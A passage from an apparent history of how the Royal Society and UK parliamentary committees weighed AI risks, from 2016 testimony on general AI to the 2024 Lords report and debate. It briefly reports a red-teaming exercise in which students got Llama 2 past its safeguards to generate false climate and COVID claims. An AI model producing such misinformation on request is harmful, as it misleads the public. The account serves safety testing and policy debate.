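**Immigration.** Schools could not quickly meet the demand for researchers. A child who started secondary school in 2017 would not finish a doctorate until about 2031. Until then, the country would depend partly on people trained elsewhere. The Society therefore wanted immigration policy to consider AI developers' needs. The Lords agreed that overseas workers were important to the UK's success in AI, and recommended more visas for people with valuable AI skills.

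## General AI and large language models: how far ahead Parliament should look

The Society's advice on regulation, data and skills was mostly about AI that people were already using. Its representatives told MPs in 2016 that this was the kind to plan for. In a letter to Nicola Blackwood that the Society published, Peter Donnelly wrote that general AI, despite the media attention it received, was "still some time from being developed". He expected the impact of machine learning to increase substantially over the next five to ten years. His examples of its current uses were voice recognition on phones, journey-planning apps and Facebook's friend suggestions.

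Nick Jennings was more definite at the hearing four weeks later. Blackwood mentioned Elon Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon", and asked what was realistic. Jennings replied that AI was routinely used for very narrow tasks, but general AI was "an extremely long way away". Graham Stringer, another member, later asked whether AI might get out of control as in *The Terminator*. Jennings said nobody in the room would be troubled by that in their lifetime, because the leap from existing technology was so difficult and "we just do not know how to do it".

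That was a good reason to think general AI was not imminent, but a weaker basis for a forecast covering fifty years or more, since researchers can find a missing method at any time. When Stringer asked about the more distant future, Philip Nelson of Research Councils UK was more careful, replying only that it was "notoriously difficult to predict".

### Proving that software is safe

Jennings gave a more useful answer to Jim Dowd, who asked how anyone could safeguard systems that keep learning when even ordinary software goes on sale with faults. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee transcript, Jennings said that developers of fixed software could now largely prove its "safety and liveness properties", if they were willing to invest in the tools. Safety means that something bad never happens, such as a signalling program letting two trains onto the same stretch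 of track, and liveness means that something good eventually happens, such as a waiting train getting a green light.

Such a proof covers everything the program could do, but only while the program stays the same. An adaptive system changes as it learns, so a proof about one version may not apply to a later one. Jennings had no general solution, so he called for basic research.

Stephen Muggleton, representing the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, suggested a more practical method: test the system, find exactly where it failed and retrain it. This deals with the faults that testers find but, unlike a proof, can't show that no others remain.

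### The case for looking decades ahead

Blackwood also put her question about general AI to the second panel. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied long-term risks, thought it extremely hard to be confident about timing. He said that across several surveys, the average AI expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of arriving within the 2020s. He conceded that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it, but thought MPs should take their judgement seriously because they know the technology better than outsiders.

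These dates are hard to reconcile with Jennings's answer, since many people in the room could expect to be alive in 2050. Jennings was talking about AI out of control, while the surveys covered human-level AI, which need not be dangerous. But Jennings had dismissed the danger on the grounds that the technology was so remote, and the experts surveyed did not think it was.

Cotton-Barratt thought general AI could change society so much that it deserved attention even if it was decades away. He thought it was too early for Parliament to settle the long-term questions, but he wanted MPs to check that rules written for current systems would still work for far more capable ones, because such rules tend to stay in place.

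He also wanted more safety research. Such research is easier once there is something to test, so for most technologies he would have called it too early, but he made an exception for AI because the effects could be so extreme. Reasonable people disagreed about how hard it would be to make machines act in line with human interests, and he did not think anyone should assume it would be easy.

He and Jennings both wanted more research into how to verify systems that learn, but they disagreed about whether distant possibilities should affect what legislators did in the meantime.

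In 2018 the Lords AI committee treated AI as narrow AI, meaning systems that perform a limited range of tasks. This suited an inquiry into the economic and social effects of existing technology, but it carried the risk Cotton-Barratt had described, that the recommendations would fit only the systems of that time.

### What the Society said outside Parliament

ChatGPT made it harder to separate narrow from general AI because it can attempt almost any task a user can describe. The Society sent no evidence to the Lords inquiry into large language models, so its views on them come from statements it made elsewhere.

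In late October 2023, the week before the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the Society held an official pre-summit meeting on AI safety. Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, attended. Smith (2023), the Society's president, wrote that delegates identified near-term risks and how likely they were. *Science x AI Safety* (Royal Society, 2023) advertised a public panel discussion on the evening of 25 October about short-, medium- and long-term risks, including a possible "existential threat".

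Postgraduate students in health and climate science took part in a red-teaming exercise, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. Within a few hours, they had used Llama 2, a model that Meta lets anyone download, to produce false and misleading scientific claims about climate change and COVID-19. The exercise showed that the model's safeguards were weak, but it did not measure how many people would believe the claims or how much harder it would have been for the students to write the same material themselves.

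Smith made much the same argument as Donnelly and Jennings, warning that hype about existential risk could distract from known problems, such as privacy, biased decision-making tools, misinformation and the effects on work. He acknowledged that some of the Society's own Fellows were among those warning of existential risk. After the summit, the Society joined the other three national academies in calling for international work on the risks of both established and frontier AI, in the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*.

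The Society's main publication of this period was *Science in the Age of AI*, a report on how AI is changing research. In a talk of the same name, Areeq Chowdhury (2024) listed the work behind the report, including a July 2023 workshop on language models and science and two workshops on AI safety that October. More than 100 researchers contributed, according to the Royal Society's *Executive summary*, which also says that the report does not cover the potential of artificial general intelligence.

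The report deals instead with whether scientists can trust AI tools. The Royal Society's *Opaque AI research tools could undermine trust and accuracy of scientific findings* (2024), which announced the report in May, warned that relying too heavily on these tools could make findings less reliable. Other researchers often cannot repeat a result because they lack the code, data or computing power, or because a company keeps its model private. The Royal Society recommended open science, which means publishing methods, code and data so that others can check them.

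The Society's two pieces of work give reasons both for and against open models. The students could misuse Llama 2 partly because it was open, while scientists struggle to check results from commercial models because those are closed. The Lords committee had heard both arguments, and its February 2024 report favoured neither open nor closed models. The committee thought banning open models would be disproportionate and probably ineffective, but wanted the government's new AI Safety Institute to find ways of tracking them after release. It also wanted researchers to have fair access to powerful computers. The Society's report later identified a lack of such access as a barrier to checking results.

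### How the Lords weighed the risks

The Lords inquiry focused from the start on what needed to happen over the next one to three years, according to its UK Parliament page. The committee heard 41 expert witnesses and read more than 900 pages of written evidence. It sorted security risks by scale, using thresholds from the government's National Risk Register.

| Risk | What the committee had in mind | Its judgement in February 2024 |
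|---|---|---|
| Near-term | Cyber attacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse material and disinformation, with "minor to moderate" effects (at most 200 deaths) | The most immediate concern; existing defences needed expanding quickly |
| Catastrophic | More than 1,000 UK deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage, for example from a biological attack | Not likely within three years, but possible |
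| Existential | A global threat to human life, for example after people lose control of AI | Almost certain not to happen within three years, and highly likely not to within ten |

The committee expected language models to make existing crimes easier and cheaper before they made new ones possible. Lyric Jain, who runs the counter-disinformation firm Logically, estimated that the Russian campaign aimed at the 2016 US election had cost at least $10 million, and that a private individual could now generate similar material for $1,000. He also said that safeguards stopped only 15% of requests for disinformation. However, a campaign also has to get people to read the material.

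The committee was less certain about catastrophic risk. Dame Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told it that, unlike for pandemics, nobody had agreed what the warning signs would be. She is a Fellow of the Royal Society but was speaking for the government. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the AI Safety Institute to address it. It also wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models, because it thought relying on companies' voluntary commitments would be naive. Without known warning signs, a judgement that catastrophe is unlikely within three years deserves only moderate confidence.

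Expert witnesses disagreed about existential risk. Phil Blunsom of the AI company Cohere saw no strong risk from language models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called them "a piece of the puzzle" on the way to superintelligent systems, and thought they lacked the ability to make and carry out long-term plans. But he could not say with any certainty that fixing this would take more than 20 years. The committee also noted surveys that put the chance of human-level AI by 2035 at 10%. This evidence is consistent with the committee's ten-year forecast, since human-level AI might arrive without threatening humanity, but it doesn't justify the phrase "highly likely".

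In its report, the House of Lords committee described concerns about existential risk as exaggerated and said the government had moved too far towards "a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". During 2023 ministers had disbanded both the AI Council and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a body the academies had helped to inspire. Meanwhile, the AI Safety Institute received £100 million for two years. Ian Hogarth, who led the taskforce that became the institute, defended these priorities, saying the national security problems were urgent and had to come first.

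The committee replied that a country without a strong AI industry would lack the experts to lead on safety. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai had told the committee that people often gain the skills needed for safety work by building commercial models. That is a good argument for supporting industry as well as safety research, but not for spending less on safety.

### The Lords debate of November 2024

Baroness Stowell, who had chaired the inquiry, opened a debate on the report on 21 November 2024. She thought its overall assessment still looked sound, but much had changed in nine months. She told peers that models had made huge advances in mathematics and reasoning and were increasingly able to work autonomously. She thought this made early warning of catastrophic risks more important, but she still saw missing the opportunities as the greatest danger. She wanted any new safety tests to apply only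 to the largest and riskiest models.

Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) also records two speeches that went further than the committee. Lord Knight agreed that catastrophe was not imminent but wanted regulation to address the risk anyway, as it does in medicine and defence. Lord Strasburger objected that the committee had given existential risk seven paragraphs out of 259 and "hoped" concern would decline. He was unwilling to rely on hope because humanity would get no second chance.

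To make his case, Strasburger quoted Lord Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who had compared preparing for potential catastrophes to insuring a house against fire. A householder buys insurance without expecting a fire, so evidence that a disaster is unlikely doesn't settle whether to prepare for it. How much to spend still depends on how unlikely the disaster is and whether the precautions would work.

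He also cited a conversation with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. When asked for good news, Hinton had replied, "It's a good time to be 76". Hinton and Rees are both Fellows of the Royal Society, and Rees is a former president. Strasburger quoted them as individuals, and their warnings were much stronger than anything the Society had told Parliament.

### The forecasts in late 2026

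Donnelly's ten years ended in April 2026. He was right about machine learning and, if anything, too cautious. His letter described a technology running in the background of phones and websites, but people now use AI directly to write, study and program. MPs who followed his advice to concentrate on uses that were already spreading would have spent their time well, since bias, privacy and the effects on jobs all became more pressing.

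The forecast about general AI now looks wrong. In early 2024 the Lords committee reported that language models still struggled with multi-step tasks, although it expected some improvement within three years. By late 2026 the best models often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. It is debatable whether this amounts to the full breadth of human abilities, but such systems are clearly not narrow AI in the sense that Jennings meant. They arrived within ten years after he told MPs that general AI was extremely far off.

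The surveys that Cotton-Barratt cited look better, though a forecast of a 10% chance for the 2020s cannot be proved right or wrong. His practical advice has held up best, since a rule for medical software still works when the software improves. But dividing AI among sector regulators works less well for general-purpose models, as Microsoft's comparison with Lego blocks had suggested to MPs.

Jennings was right that verification was a problem, but it turned out to be wider than he described. He thought the problem lay in systems that keep adapting, and that developers could largely check static software. Large language models resemble static software in that developers usually fix their internal settings before release. Yet John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at York, told the Lords inquiry that the kind of analysis used in civil aviation was not yet possible for language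 models. Like Jennings in 2016, he thought it should be a research priority.
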